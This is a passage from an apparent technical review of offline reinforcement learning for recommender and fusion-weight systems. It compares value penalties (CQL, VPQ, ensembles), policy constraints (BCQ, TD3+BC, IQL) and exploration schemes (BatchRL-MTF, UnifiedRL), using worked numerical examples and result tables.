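Suppose the logs contain setting A 90% of the time and setting B 10% of the time, and the new policy would choose each half the time. With α at 0.1, CQL lowers the critic's estimate for B by 0.4 and raises its estimate for A by about 0.04. If the critic's target was accurate, its estimate for A is now slightly too high, but its average over the policy's own choices is about 0.18 too low. Kumar and colleagues set out to guarantee that the predicted value of the policy as a whole would not exceed its true value. A simpler version, which leaves out the upward push on logged actions, puts every prediction below the true value, but Levine and colleagues report that it tends to underestimate far too much.

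One practical version replaces the average Q-value over the policy's actions with the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all actions, which smoothly approximates the highest Q-value. Training then pushes down most strongly on whichever action currently has the highest estimate, which is where maximisation bias causes harm. The sum is hard to estimate from samples when actions have many dimensions, and Kumar and colleagues found that a variant that samples from the previous policy was more stable.

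In experiments on simulated robots and Atari games, CQL often achieved two to five times the return of earlier offline methods. On several sets of human demonstrations, it was the only method that beat simple imitation.

CQL's penalty depends on a ratio, not on the amount of data. On a large platform, an action that makes up 0.1% of a billion records has a million records behind it, so its estimate may be excellent. At a given α, CQL still penalises it as much as an action that appears once in a log of a thousand records. The theory allows α to shrink as data accumulate, but α is one number for the whole log and has to be large enough for the worst-covered state, so estimates in well-covered states are lowered more than they need to be.

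A log that mixes good and bad behaviour causes a related problem. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that, in tests on two simulated robots, CQL did worse as the share of random actions mixed with expert actions in the log rose. Some decline is natural with less expert data, but CQL's formula suggests another cause. Random actions make the expert's actions rarer in the log, and CQL penalises a policy more for choosing rarer actions.

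### Disagreement between critics

Another way to measure uncertainty is to train several critics on the same log from different random starting points and take the standard deviation of their predictions. The predictions should be close where data are plentiful but can differ elsewhere.

Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, describes the best-known version, SAC-N, which uses the lowest prediction of *N* critics in the Bellman target. This is maximisation bias in reverse. If the predictions are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of two is on average about 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 50 about 2.2. Adding critics therefore strengthens the penalty but takes more computation. Zhang and colleagues at Tencent use the mildest form, taking the lower of two critics' predictions. A refinement called EDAC trains the critics to have different slopes with respect to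 the action. This suits actor-critic methods, because the actor follows the critic's slope.

However, critics with the same design can all make the same mistake. In the content-share example, a group of straight-line critics would all fit the same line once the noise was averaged out, and would agree perfectly on a badly wrong prediction. Ensembles detect errors that depend on chance in the data or in training, but they can miss errors that come from an assumption every member shares.

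MOPO (Model-Based Offline Policy Optimization, 2020) penalises the reward instead of the critic's prediction. It learns several models that predict the next state, and the policy then practises on simulated experience from them. In Upadhyay's summary, the reward for each simulated step is

r(s, a) − λ × (uncertainty of the models about the next state).

The penalty enters the critic's targets through the reward, so the critic needs no special treatment. Penalties add up over the steps, so a policy that stays in unfamiliar regions is penalized much more than one that passes through them. A harsher approach puts a very large penalty on any step into a region where the models disagree beyond a threshold. In a recommender, the models would have to predict how users' states change after recommendations those users have never received, which is much the same difficulty the critic has.

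### Pessimistic reward models for a single recommendation

The clearest evidence for pessimism in recommenders comes from an easier problem, where the reward is an immediate click and the current recommendation doesn't affect later ones. In *Pessimistic Decision-Making for Recommender Systems*, Jeunen and Goethals (2023) extend work they began in 2021 and show that maximisation bias, which they call the optimiser's curse, causes problems in this setting even without bootstrapping.

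They illustrate their remedy with three items and a prior belief that a quarter of recommendations get a click. This prior counts as much as four observations. The last column below subtracts one standard deviation from each estimate, as a simple version of their lower bound.

| Item | Clicks / showings | Observed rate | Estimate with prior | Estimate minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
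| 1 | 1 / 2 | 50% | 33% | 16% |
| 2 | 3 / 7 | 43% | 36% | 22% |
| 3 | 33 / 93 | 35% | 35% | 30% |

A different item ranks first in each column of estimates. Item 1 has the highest raw rate, but it was shown only twice. The prior corrects for this and puts item 2 first, about one percentage point ahead of item 3. Item 3 has the highest lower bound because its average is almost as good as item 2's and far more certain.

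For a full recommender they use ridge regression, a linear model that gives both a prediction and its variance from a formula. They compute the score by subtracting α standard deviations from the prediction. They tested it in RecoGym, a simulator of a shopping site, where the true click probabilities are known. One setting had 250 items and a logging policy that never showed items at random. The ordinary policy got a click rate of 1.6%, and its predictions were on average 5.2 percentage points too high. Pessimism removed this average error and raised the click rate by 28%. Across all settings, the gain averaged 16% and reached 95%.

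Pessimism helped most with small logs, many items and little randomness in the logging policy. When the logs came from random recommendations, it still made the predictions more accurate but hardly changed the click rate. The estimates for all items were then about equally uncertain, so the penalty lowered every score by a similar amount and didn't change their order.

Jeunen and Goethals acknowledge that catalogues of hundreds of thousands of items need further research, and that their method ignores long-term effects. They also compared values of α using the simulator's true probabilities, which no platform has.

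Cief and colleagues extended the idea from single items to ranked lists. The number of possible lists is enormous, so they compute a lower bound for each item and combine the bounds through a model of how people read lists. In one such model, the user scans from the top and stops at the first attractive item. The chance of a click is then

1 − (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂) … (1 − θ_K),

where θ_k is the chance that the item in position *k* attracts the user. Replacing each θ with its lower bound gives a lower bound for the whole list. On four real ranking datasets, this beat methods that ignored uncertainty. Fusion weights offer no such shortcut, because one set of weights reorders the whole candidate list at once.

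### Value Penalized Q-learning

Gao and colleagues designed Value Penalized Q-learning, or VPQ, for long-term value in recommenders with many items. Each item is an action, the state summarises the last ten items a user interacted with, and the reward is 1 for a purchase and 0.2 for a click. Like SAC-N, VPQ measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several critics. The difference lies in how it uses that number. The usual approach subtracts it inside the Bellman target:

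r + γ × highest value of [ Q(s′, a) − λ × uncertainty ].

VPQ multiplies instead:

r + γ × highest value of [ Q(s′, a) × W ], with W = 1 / (1 + λ × uncertainty).

With λ = 20 and an uncertainty of 0.05, subtraction lowers every prediction by 1, so 4 becomes 3 and 0.4 becomes −0.6. Multiplication halves them to 2 and 0.2. Multiplication takes the most from large, uncertain predictions, which would otherwise be selected as the maximum, and it never makes a positive value negative.

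Gao and colleagues argue that subtraction is hard to tune with a large catalogue. If the predictions for unfamiliar items vary around a mean μ with standard deviation σ, the highest of 10,000 is about μ + 3.8σ. Subtracting λσ leaves μ + (3.8 − λ)σ. With λ below 3.8, noise still inflates the target. Above 3.8, noise pushes the target down without limit, and negative values can make training unstable. Multiplication leaves

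(μ + 3.8σ) / (1 + λσ),

which stays positive and approaches 3.8/λ as σ grows. With λ at 20 this limit is 0.19, roughly the reward for one click. The formula also reveals a weakness: if μ is below 0.19, more noise raises the target toward that limit. VPQ therefore caps the overestimation of poor items and doesn't remove it.

Each round of training has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of recorded steps and a set of random mixing weights for the critics.
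2. For every possible next item, compute the standard deviation of the critics' predictions and their weighted average.
3. Multiply the average by W.
4. Take the highest result, discount it and add the recorded reward to form the target.
5. Move the critics' weighted average prediction for the logged item toward that target.

The random mixing comes from an earlier method, Random Ensemble Mixture, and keeps the critics diverse. VPQ does not need to estimate how often the old recommender showed each item, which is difficult with a large catalogue.

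The network has one output for the critic and a second that learns to predict the next item in the log. The critic's value for that item sets how much the example counts in training, but only the second output ranks items when the system makes recommendations. An inflated Q-value can therefore raise an item's ranking only if the item appears in the logs, which limits critic exploitation even before any penalty applies.

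Gao and colleagues tested VPQ on two public shopping datasets, Retailrocket and Yoochoose, by adding it to three existing models that predict a user's next item. They measured how often the correct item was among the top 20 and how high it ranked, separately for clicks and purchases on each dataset. The table gives the percentage change in the sum of these eight scores when VPQ is added to each model, averaged over five runs.

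| Added method | Caser | NextItNet | SASRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPQ (multiplied penalty) | +6.73 | +6.64 | +9.44 |
| Ensemble with subtracted penalty | +4.92 | +2.85 | +4.35 |
| Ensemble without penalty | +5.12 | +2.62 | +4.37 |
| CQL | +4.40 | +2.89 | +6.12 |
| Actor-critic without penalty | +4.47 | +0.78 | +6.35 |
| Uncertainty-weighted actor-critic | −2.60 | +3.48 | +4.63 |

VPQ scored highest with all three models. But much of the gain came from using an ensemble, which improved the scores by 2.6% to 5.1% without any penalty. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty added almost nothing to that, while a multiplicative one added 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points. CQL did slightly worse than the unpenalised actor-critic with two of the three models. With Caser on Yoochoose, every added method, including VPQ, predicted clicks less well than the base model, though the total doesn't show this.

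Another test compared ways of using the critic. Ranking items by Q-value alone did worst on both datasets, below the base model with no critic. Training the critic as a side task, without using its values, beat the base model, apparently because the network learned a better summary of the user. So part of VPQ's gain comes from this extra training rather than from better long-term estimates.

Q-values alone may have performed poorly because the penalised critic still overrated unsuitable items. Alternatively, the critic's estimates of long-term value may have been accurate but scored poorly because the test only measures how well a method predicts the next logged item. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it gives no support for ranking items using only a critic's estimates, even pessimistic ones.

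### Pessimism about return times

VPQ penalizes an uncertain action by multiplying its estimated value by a number below 1, which works only if values are positive and higher is better. Gao and colleagues admit that the method fails for negative values. It also fails for a return-time critic like RLUR's, where values are positive but lower is better. There, the multiplication shortens the predicted return time, which makes an uncertain action look better.

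Suppose the critic predicts a total of 20 for familiar fusion weights, with W at 0.9, and 24 for unfamiliar ones, with W at 0.5. Multiplying by W gives 18 and 12. Because lower totals are better, the actor prefers the unfamiliar weights, even though the critic's original prediction for them was worse. Adding VPQ to RLUR unchanged would therefore encourage the actor to choose unfamiliar weights, which VPQ is meant to prevent.

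Gao and colleagues suggest a linear change to the rewards when values might be negative, and the same step works here. RLUR's reward at the end of a session lies between 0 and 3, so the platform could subtract it from 3. The total becomes 60 minus the old total, and higher is better. The example's values become 40 and 36, and the multiplication reduces them to 36 and 18, so the familiar weights score higher.

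The other methods also need reversing, as taking the lower of two critics did. CQL should raise estimated return times for the policy's actions and lower them for logged ones, and MOPO should add its penalty instead of subtracting it.

Even with the sign corrected, multiplication fits retention poorly. Gao and colleagues point out that W acts like a smaller discount factor. With γ at 0.99 and W at 0.5, the effective discount is 0.495, which shortens the critic's horizon from 100 steps to about two. A shopping critic still receives rewards from clicks and purchases at each step, but RLUR's retention critic receives its reward only at the end of the session. If mild uncertainty keeps W at 0.9 throughout a session of 20 requests, only about 12% of the value at the end remains in the prediction for the start. Subtracted penalties also accumulate, but they don't shrink the differences between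 later outcomes.

### How strong should the penalty be?

Every method here has a number that sets its strength, and one objection is that the choice is arbitrary. The policy still exploits the critic if the number is too low and ignores real evidence if it is too high. Kumar and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient α, but it contains constants that a platform doesn't know. Gao and colleagues found that λ = 20 worked best for all three models on both datasets, but that value depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten would make the critics' disagreement ten times larger and the same λ far harsher.

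Upadhyay partly addresses this by calibrating the disagreement against data. UNIQ sets aside a fifth of the log and measures the gap there between each predicted value and the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It then divides the critics' disagreement by a high percentile of these gaps. The resulting ratio has no units, and a value above 1 suggests that the logs cover a state poorly. UNIQ makes its value estimates more cautious in those states and less cautious elsewhere.

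On nine simulated robot tasks, this method scored 85.2 on average, compared with 81.6 for a similar method that applies the same caution everywhere. On one mixed-quality log from a hopping robot, removing the calibration cut the score from 59.3 to 16.1.

But UNIQ also subtracts κ times the raw disagreement from its targets, and Upadhyay still had to set κ for each task. The same hopping robot scored 59.3 under the full system, which set κ to 0, but only 13.7 when κ was 1 for every task. Across four tasks, the average score fell steadily from 57.7 to 45.3 as a shared κ rose from 0 to 2. These comparisons used a single training run each, but the differences are large. Upadhyay names choosing κ automatically as the next step. A more basic limit is that the held-out records come from the same log, so they measure the critic's errors where data exist, not where data are missing and the penalty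 matters most.

Maximising even a perfectly calibrated lower bound may be the wrong goal. Jiang and Xie point out that, under uncertainty, the policy with the best worst-case value can differ from the one with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the loss compared with the best available choice. Suppose one setting of the weights is known to give 63% next-day retention, and another gives somewhere between 62% and 68%. A pessimistic method would choose the first because its lower bound is higher, but that could lose up to five percentage points of retention, while choosing the second could lose at most one.

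## Second view: keep the policy close to what was logged

A penalty on the critic's predictions works only if it is large enough. If the critic overrates some unfamiliar fusion weights by 5 points and the penalty removes 4, the actor may still move toward them. A policy constraint instead keeps the policy near actions the platform has already tried, so even a large overestimate further away has little or no effect.

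Zhang and colleagues chose a constraint for BatchRL-MTF, Tencent's system for setting fusion weights on a short-video platform. They argue that when user feedback is noisy, a penalty on values may leave some out-of-distribution actions attractive, while a hard constraint removes them. When they trained both kinds of policy on the same logs, the critic trained with CQL, the penalty method, took longer to converge and its policy's output was more volatile, which they consider fatal on a large platform that needs stability. An actor-critic method with neither safeguard chose extreme weights outside the logged range, and its value estimates grew exponentially early in training and never converged.

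However, the CQL policy scored slightly higher than BatchRL-MTF, both in the team's offline estimate and with live users. Tencent's evidence therefore supports using constraints for stability, but not for better average results.

### How BatchRL-MTF picks its weights

BatchRL-MTF uses batch-constrained Q-learning, or BCQ, which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in their paper on learning from fixed logs. The action is a list of 12 fusion weights, each rescaled to run from −1 to 1. For each request, the system takes three steps:

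1. A generative model proposes several sets of weights that resemble those in the logs for similar users.
2. A second network shifts each proposed weight by at most 0.15 in either direction, toward values the critic rates higher.
3. The system uses the shifted set with the highest critic score.

The generative model is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns a logged state and its weights into a short random code, and its decoder reconstructs the weights from the code and the state. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a term that keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. Given a user's state and a new random code, the decoder can then produce plausible weights for that user.

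The same limit applies when the critics learn. The Bellman target is

r + γ × highest value over the shifted proposals of [ the lower of Q₁(s′, a′) and Q₂(s′, a′) ],

where Q₁ and Q₂ are twin critics. An overestimate for weights far from the logs therefore can't enter the target, which blocks the main route by which errors spread to well-covered actions. Fujimoto and colleagues' original version mixes the lower prediction with the higher one, giving more weight to the lower.

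Each of the 12 weights can shift by at most 0.15, or 7.5% of its range, but if all of them shift that far, the total distance is 0.15 × √12, or about 0.52. Whether the critic is still reliable at that distance depends on how densely the logs fill the space around the proposal.

The size of the shift and the number of proposals determine how much BCQ copies the behaviour policy and how much it optimises. With one proposal and no shift, it only imitates. It becomes ordinary Q-learning, with no protection against critic exploitation, when the number of proposals is unlimited and the shift can span the whole action range.

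Tencent retrains the model every day on the previous three days of data, so the limit moves with the logs. If a policy shifts its weights by 0.15 today, it helps produce the logs that tomorrow's policy is kept close to. Over several weeks the policy could move far from where it started, although real users' reactions would correct the critic along the way.

### Charging the actor for distance

A softer constraint keeps the whole range of actions available but makes distance from the logs costly. *Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form of this objective as the critic's score for the policy's actions minus a weighted penalty for departing from logged behaviour. In *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto and Gu (2021) proposed a very simple version, TD3+BC, in which the actor maximises

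λ × Q(s, π(s)) − ( π(s) − a )², averaged over the recorded steps.

The second term is a behaviour cloning penalty, which on its own would train the policy to copy the logged action *a*. Because λ multiplies the critic's score here, a larger λ means a weaker constraint. Fujimoto and Gu added this term to an existing algorithm by changing one line of code, and rescaled the state features. On simulated robot tasks, the modified algorithm matched the leading offline methods in less than half the running time. Fujimoto and Gu note that there is "no fundamental argument" for preferring one measure of distance to another.

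The strength of the penalty matters a great deal. In the content example, the logged shares average 0.2 and the critic's score rises with a slope of 0.1, so the policy settles at a share of

0.2 + 0.05λ.

With λ at 2, the policy stops at 0.3, the edge of the logs. With λ at 4, it reaches the true optimum of 0.4 by luck, and with λ at 16 it goes to 1. Nothing in the logs shows which value of λ is right. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls policy constraints the most direct and widely adopted remedy for overestimation, but adds that they depend crucially on this scaling. Choi and colleagues found that scores fell as they gave an actor more freedom, which is consistent with that dependence.

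Squared distance is also a problem when the logs mix several policies, as a large platform's usually do. Suppose one version of a recommender always used a share of 0.1 and another always used 0.3. The penalty is smallest at 0.2, which neither version tried. BCQ's generator can propose 0.1 or 0.3 instead of their average. BEAR, a method by Kumar, Fu and colleagues, uses a support constraint, which requires only that the policy's actions fall where logged actions occur, not that it choose them as often as the logged policies did. *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering* (2025) places BEAR between BCQ and TD3+BC in the development of these methods.

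In recommenders, cloning seems to work best alongside a value penalty. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two in *An Efficient Continuous Control Perspective for Reinforcement-Learning-based Sequential Recommendation*. Removing either one made the system worse at predicting the next logged item, and removing cloning hurt more. Without the value penalty, the system did worse than the base model with no reinforcement learning. Cloning also helps the network learn useful descriptions of the items, so part of its benefit may be unrelated to caution. Making the cloning penalty too strong also hurt predictions, because it left the critic with too little influence.

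Constraints also may not deliver the stability that Zhang and colleagues wanted. Fujimoto and Gu found that policies trained offline, including their own, performed very differently from one trial to the next and depending on exactly when training stopped. The same base algorithm was much steadier when trained with live interaction. They suspect that the offline policies meet states they never experienced in training, which limiting actions alone doesn't prevent.

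### Never asking about unseen actions

BCQ and TD3+BC still use the critic to rate actions that are only similar to logged ones. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces IQL, which avoids this by training the critic only on state-action pairs from the log. IQL is still designed to estimate the value of the best logged action, not just the average one.

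It does this with a second function, V(s), which estimates how good a state is. Training minimises

| τ − 1[Q(s, a) < V(s)] | × ( Q(s, a) − V(s) )², averaged over logged actions,

where the bracketed term is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. With τ at 0.5, this is ordinary averaging. With τ at 0.9, an estimate that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is equally far too high, so V(s) rises toward the value of the better actions. The result is called an expectile.

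Suppose two settings of the fusion weights are equally common in the logs and are worth 10 and 20. The average is 15, and the 0.9 expectile is 19. If the better setting makes up only 1% of the logs, the 0.9 expectile is about 10.8. IQL can therefore miss a good but rare action unless τ is very close to 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes τ as the degree of optimism within the data, and says a value such as 0.7 balances favoring the best observed actions against noise in a finite sample.

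The critic then learns from the target r + γV(s′), which contains no action for the next state. Learning V and the critic separately also reduces the effect of luck. The critic averages over what followed each action, and V then gives more weight to the better actions. If IQL instead took a high expectile of the targets themselves, a user who happened to return early would make the preceding action look good. This matters for retention because return times depend heavily on outside events. A rarely logged action can still have a misleading average.

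Finally, the policy learns by imitation, with each logged action weighted by

exp( β × ( Q(s, a) − V(s) ) ).

With β at 3, a logged action rated one point above V(s) gets about 20 times the weight of one rated equal to V(s). The actor never follows the critic's gradient toward unlogged actions. A neural network can still output actions between the ones it imitates, but those outputs never enter the critic's targets. For a critic like RLUR's, where lower values are better, τ would have to be below 0.5 and the exponent would need a minus sign.

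### Xiao and Wang's five constraints

Fusion weights have a natural distance, but items don't. When the action is a choice from a catalogue, a constraint has to compare probabilities. Xiao and Wang (2021) tested five ways of doing this in *A General Offline Reinforcement Learning Framework for Interactive Recommendation*. They started from an actor-critic method whose policy gives each item a probability, and added one constraint at a time:

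- **Support constraint:** the actor pays a penalty for the probability it gives to items that the behaviour policy rarely showed. The printed formula has a minus sign that would reward this instead, which is probably a misprint.
- **Supervised regularisation:** the actor also learns to predict the next logged item. Training adjusts the strength of this term to keep the gap between the two policies below a set limit.
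- **Policy constraint:** the actor imitates logged items, with more weight on those the critic rates highly, much as in the last step of IQL.
- **Dual constraints:** a separate model estimates how likely the behaviour policy was to show each item. Unlikely items lose value in both the actor's objective and the critic's targets.
- **Reward extrapolation:** the logarithm of that estimated probability, times a constant α, becomes part of the reward. An item ten times less likely than another loses an extra 2.3α.

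Supervised regularisation and the policy constraint both use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, but in opposite directions. Supervised regularisation penalises a policy mainly for rarely choosing logged items, even bad ones, while the policy constraint penalises it mainly for choosing items that are not in the logs, which leaves it freer to drop poor recommendations. Both penalties apply only to the current step. Dual constraints and reward extrapolation also penalise choosing an item that leads to unusual recommendations later.

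Xiao and Wang used the two shopping datasets on which Gao and colleagues later tested VPQ. The table shows how often each method's top five suggestions included the next logged item. All the methods used the same type of recurrent network.

| Method | RecSys (26,702 items) | Kaggle (70,852 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning only | 28.8% | 22.3% |
| Q-learning with a deep network | 21.3% | 14.7% |
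| Actor-critic, no constraint | 23.4% | 16.7% |
| + support constraint | 29.9% | 23.5% |
| + supervised regularisation | 32.0% | 25.9% |
| + policy constraint | 30.8% | 23.5% |
| + dual constraints | 32.7% | 26.6% |
| + reward extrapolation | 31.3% | 25.3% |

Without a constraint, reinforcement learning did clearly worse than predicting the next item, but with any of the constraints it did better. Dual constraints also came first when the researchers counted only purchases and additions to a shopping basket, which are much rarer than clicks.

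As with VPQ, the test measures only how well a method predicts the next logged item, which favours policies that stay close to the logs. The gain over supervised learning is more informative because supervised learning simply copies the logs, but the gain is only a few percentage points.

The ranking of the five is less certain. Wang and colleagues retested the two strongest on three other datasets with three types of network. Supervised regularisation beat dual constraints in all nine combinations, the opposite of what Xiao and Wang found. Using some constraint seems to matter much more than which one is used, which is consistent with Fujimoto and Gu's remark about distance measures.

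### RLUR's regulariser

Cai and colleagues report that adding a behaviour cloning loss to RLUR either failed to stabilise training or made it learn too slowly from its data. They replaced it with what they call soft regularisation, which multiplies the actor's loss L by

exp( max( λ × ( log p − log p_b ), 0 ) ).

Here *p* is the probability density the current policy gives an action, and p_b is the density the behaviour policy gave it. The live system sets λ to 1.5. Cai and colleagues explain that samples with a larger shift between the two policies get less weight.

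The printed formula does not do this. It simplifies to (p / p_b)^λ or 1, whichever is larger, so no sample gets a weight below 1. A sample counts more when the current policy is more likely than the old one to choose its action. The weight is about 2.8 if the current policy is twice as likely to choose it, and about 32 if it is ten times as likely.

The effect on training depends on whether the program treats the factor as a fixed number, which Cai and colleagues do not specify. If it does, the sign of the loss does not affect the direction of the update. The actor still follows the critics, but takes larger steps on the samples that have shifted most.

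If the program also differentiates the factor, the sign of the loss matters. For an action with a ratio of 2 and a loss of 10, the product is about 28, and the actor can reduce it to 10 by returning to the old policy's density. A positive loss therefore pulls the policy back, as a regulariser should. With a loss of −10, the product is about −28, and returning to the old density would raise it to −10. Since training minimises the product, it pushes the ratio further up.

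RLUR's loss subtracts predicted feedback from predicted return time, so it can be positive or negative. An accurate return-time prediction is at most 60, while the feedback part could easily reach the hundreds. The formula encourages deviation when the loss is negative, which is probably most of the time unless Kuaishou rescales these quantities before training.

The regulariser has another weakness if the action in the formula is the logged one, as the paper's notation implies. Suppose the old policy drew a weight from a narrow bell curve centred on 1, and the new policy's curve is centred on 2. The logged values near 1 are very unlikely under the new policy, so *p* is far below p_b. The factor is then exactly 1, and the regulariser has no effect even though the policy has moved well away from the logs.

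Replacing "max" with "min" would make the formula match the explanation, because samples whose logged action the new policy no longer tends to choose would then get a weight below 1. The published formula may therefore be a misprint, and the deployed code may differ from it. Even the corrected formula would only make the actor's updates on those samples smaller. It would not move the actor back towards the logged actions, as cloning does. Cai and colleagues never tested RLUR with only the regulariser removed, so RLUR's good results with live users are not evidence that the regulariser works.

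### Can a constrained policy beat its logs?

The main objection to constraints is that a policy can't improve much on its data if it has to stay close to them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour policy limits their own system's performance and that searching within the logs can end at a local optimum, so they also explore with live users.

Supporters reply that the best policy within the logs can be far better than any policy that produced them. *Expert or not?* (2025) describes offline reinforcement learning as combining useful segments from several mediocre sequences. Imitation can do this only by chance, because it doesn't distinguish useful segments from the rest.

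Fujimoto and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple setting, where the program keeps a separate value for each state and action, and an action taken in a given state always has the same result. If the log consists of complete sequences, batch-constrained learning finds the best policy that uses only logged actions, and this policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy. They also tested BCQ on 100,000 steps from an expert robot controller that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ clearly outperformed this controller, while plain imitation and unconstrained methods did poorly.

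Kostrikov and colleagues provide a stricter test with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. In the medium and large mazes, the logs contain few or no good routes from start to finish, so a policy has to join the first part of one route to the last part of another. The average scores on four such tasks were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.0 |
| One round of policy improvement | 0.1 |
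| TD3+BC | 3.5 |
| CQL | 36.4 |
| IQL | 57.1 |

IQL did best even though it never evaluated an unlogged action during training. TD3+BC's low score shows that recombination isn't automatic. A penalty that pulls the policy toward every logged action, useful or not, can prevent it. One round of improvement fails because its critic values each state by what the old policy went on to do, and that policy rarely reached the goal. In a smaller maze with one perfect route and 99 random ones, this critic's values shrank too quickly with distance from the goal, while IQL's stayed close to the true ones.

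A recommender could benefit in the same way if one past version handled the start of a session well and another handled the end. But two users are never in exactly the same state, whereas two routes through a maze can cross at the same spot. Joining the users' histories therefore depends on the critic's estimate of which users are similar enough, and that estimate can also be wrong.

In the content example, a policy that keeps to logged shares can use 0.3 every day and beat the average retention in the logs, even if no earlier version used 0.3 consistently. It can't reach the best share of 0.4, because the logs don't include that share.

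## Third view: collect data on purpose and loosen the limits

Penalties and constraints both assume a fixed log, but a platform with millions of daily users could try a content share of 0.4 on some of them. Supporters of this view attribute overestimation to missing data and would rather collect that data than compensate for the gaps. Liu and colleagues at Tencent News add that strict constraints waste information gained from exploration. The platform chose the exploratory actions itself, so it knows which actions the log covers, but the usual offline methods don't use this knowledge and set tighter limits than the data require.

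In the content example, this works even with a straight-line critic. In each round, the platform spreads its users evenly over shares within 0.1 of the current policy, fits a line to the results and moves to the better edge. Starting at 0.2, it tries shares from 0.1 to 0.3, finds a slope of 0.1 and moves to 0.3. It then tries 0.2 to 0.4, finds a slope of 0.05 and moves to 0.4. In the third round the slope is zero, so the policy stays at 0.4, which is the best share. All three lines give badly wrong predictions for a share of 1, but the policy never moves far enough in one round to act on that error.

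### Random weights or small changes

Zhang and colleagues compared two sets of exploratory data for BatchRL-MTF. Random exploration draws all 12 fusion weights from a normal distribution, regardless of the current policy. Action-noise exploration adds normally distributed noise to the current policy's weights. A mixed scheme takes half of its training data from each. The team tested the resulting policies live for a month against Bayesian optimisation, a search method that gives every user the same weights.

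| Training data | Time in app | Share of plays with a positive interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Random exploration only | +0.862% | −1.282% |
| Half random, half action-noise | +2.216% | +9.118% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that noisy exploration over the whole action space damaged the user experience. That would explain losses while the platform was collecting data, but the test compared policies trained afterwards. BCQ may be a better explanation, because it generates weights similar to those in the log. After random exploration, most of the generated weights are poor, and the critic can only pick the best of them and shift it slightly.

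The team did not test action noise alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether the random half helped at all.

### How UnifiedRL works

UnifiedRL, which Liu and colleagues first called IntegratedRL-MTF, drops random exploration and ties the limit on the actor to the range that the platform has explored. Its action is a list of ten numbers in the fusion formula, each rescaled to run from −1 to 1. One round has four steps:

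1. For a group of users, the system adds noise to each of the current policy's weights, drawn evenly from −0.15 to 0.15.
2. It trains 24 critics on the resulting log, independently of one another.
3. It trains an actor to raise the critics' average score, with penalties for leaving the explored range and for choosing weights on which the critics disagree.
4. The new policy becomes the centre of the next round of exploration.

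Liu and colleagues ran five rounds of one day each. Each round allowed a weight to move by at most 0.15, so without any penalty it could move by up to 0.75 over all five.

They chose 0.15 after finding that a newly trained policy's weights seldom differ much from the previous policy's. If constraints shaped the earlier policies, this is weak evidence that good weights are close by. BatchRL-MTF, for example, limits its shifts to 0.15.

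The actor minimises

−(average score) + 1.2 × (range penalty) + 0.2 × (standard deviation of the 24 scores).

The range penalty is zero inside the explored range. Outside it, the penalty for a weight is

ω × exp( distance past the edge / (0.3 × width of the range) ),

where ω is a constant and the width is 0.3. With ω at 1, the penalty is 1 just past the edge, about 2.7 at a distance of 0.09 and about 28 at a distance of 0.3.

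This shape is well suited to stopping critic exploitation. Just past the edge, the penalty term rises by about 13 points per unit of weight, so the actor stops at the edge if the critics' scores rise more slowly than that. Even if the scores rise ten times as fast as the penalty does there, the actor gets only about 0.2 past the edge. Under the squared penalty in TD3+BC, by contrast, a critic slope ten times as steep takes the policy ten times as far from the logged action. UnifiedRL loosens the limits on the actor inside the range, where it relies on dense data and the critics' disagreement, a mild form of pessimism, to limit exploitation.

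Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *An Enhanced-State Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Multi-Task Fusion*, kept this exploration scheme but cut the number of critics to ten to save computation. Their system also adds the range penalty to the critics' loss whenever the next action falls outside the explored range. As printed, that term doesn't depend on the critics' parameters, so it can't change what they learn. To affect their learning, it would have to lower the Bellman target.

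### Is the exploration a thousand times as efficient?

Tencent News previously explored using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Liu and colleagues estimate that their own scheme is about 2¹⁰ (1,024) times as efficient for the same density of exploration. They base this estimate on the shapes of the two distributions and did not measure it.

The figure of 1,024 amounts to a factor of two for each of the ten weights, which is roughly right. A uniform draw always lands within 0.15 of the current weight, while a Gaussian draw does so 54.7% of the time. All ten Gaussian draws land in range together only 0.547¹⁰ of the time, or about 0.24%, so the uniform scheme puts about 420 times as many samples inside the explored box. Its samples are about 170 times as dense as the Gaussian samples at the centre of the box and 2,800 times as dense at the corners, so 1,024 is a reasonable figure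 for filling the box evenly.

But a critic may not need samples spread evenly through the box. To learn whether raising a weight helps, it needs contrast between high and low settings, which wider noise provides. The Gaussian noise has a variance of 0.04 and the uniform noise 0.0075, so if the outcome changes roughly linearly over this range, each Gaussian sample carries about 5.3 times as much information about the slope. The uniform scheme could therefore be hundreds of times better or five times worse, depending on how sharply the outcome curves and how much the weights interact.

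The experiments don't show whether UnifiedRL's gain over IQL came from better data, looser limits or both, because the rival methods learned from data collected with Gaussian noise and UnifiedRL from data collected with uniform noise. Both datasets took five days to collect and held about 6.8 million sessions. On the team's offline ranking measure, IQL scored 0.7906, UnifiedRL without repeated rounds scored 0.7941, and UnifiedRL with five rounds scored 0.7953. UnifiedRL also came first in a live test. The smaller gain from repeated rounds is easier to interpret, since both versions used the same algorithm and the same kind of noise.

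### Does good data make caution unnecessary?

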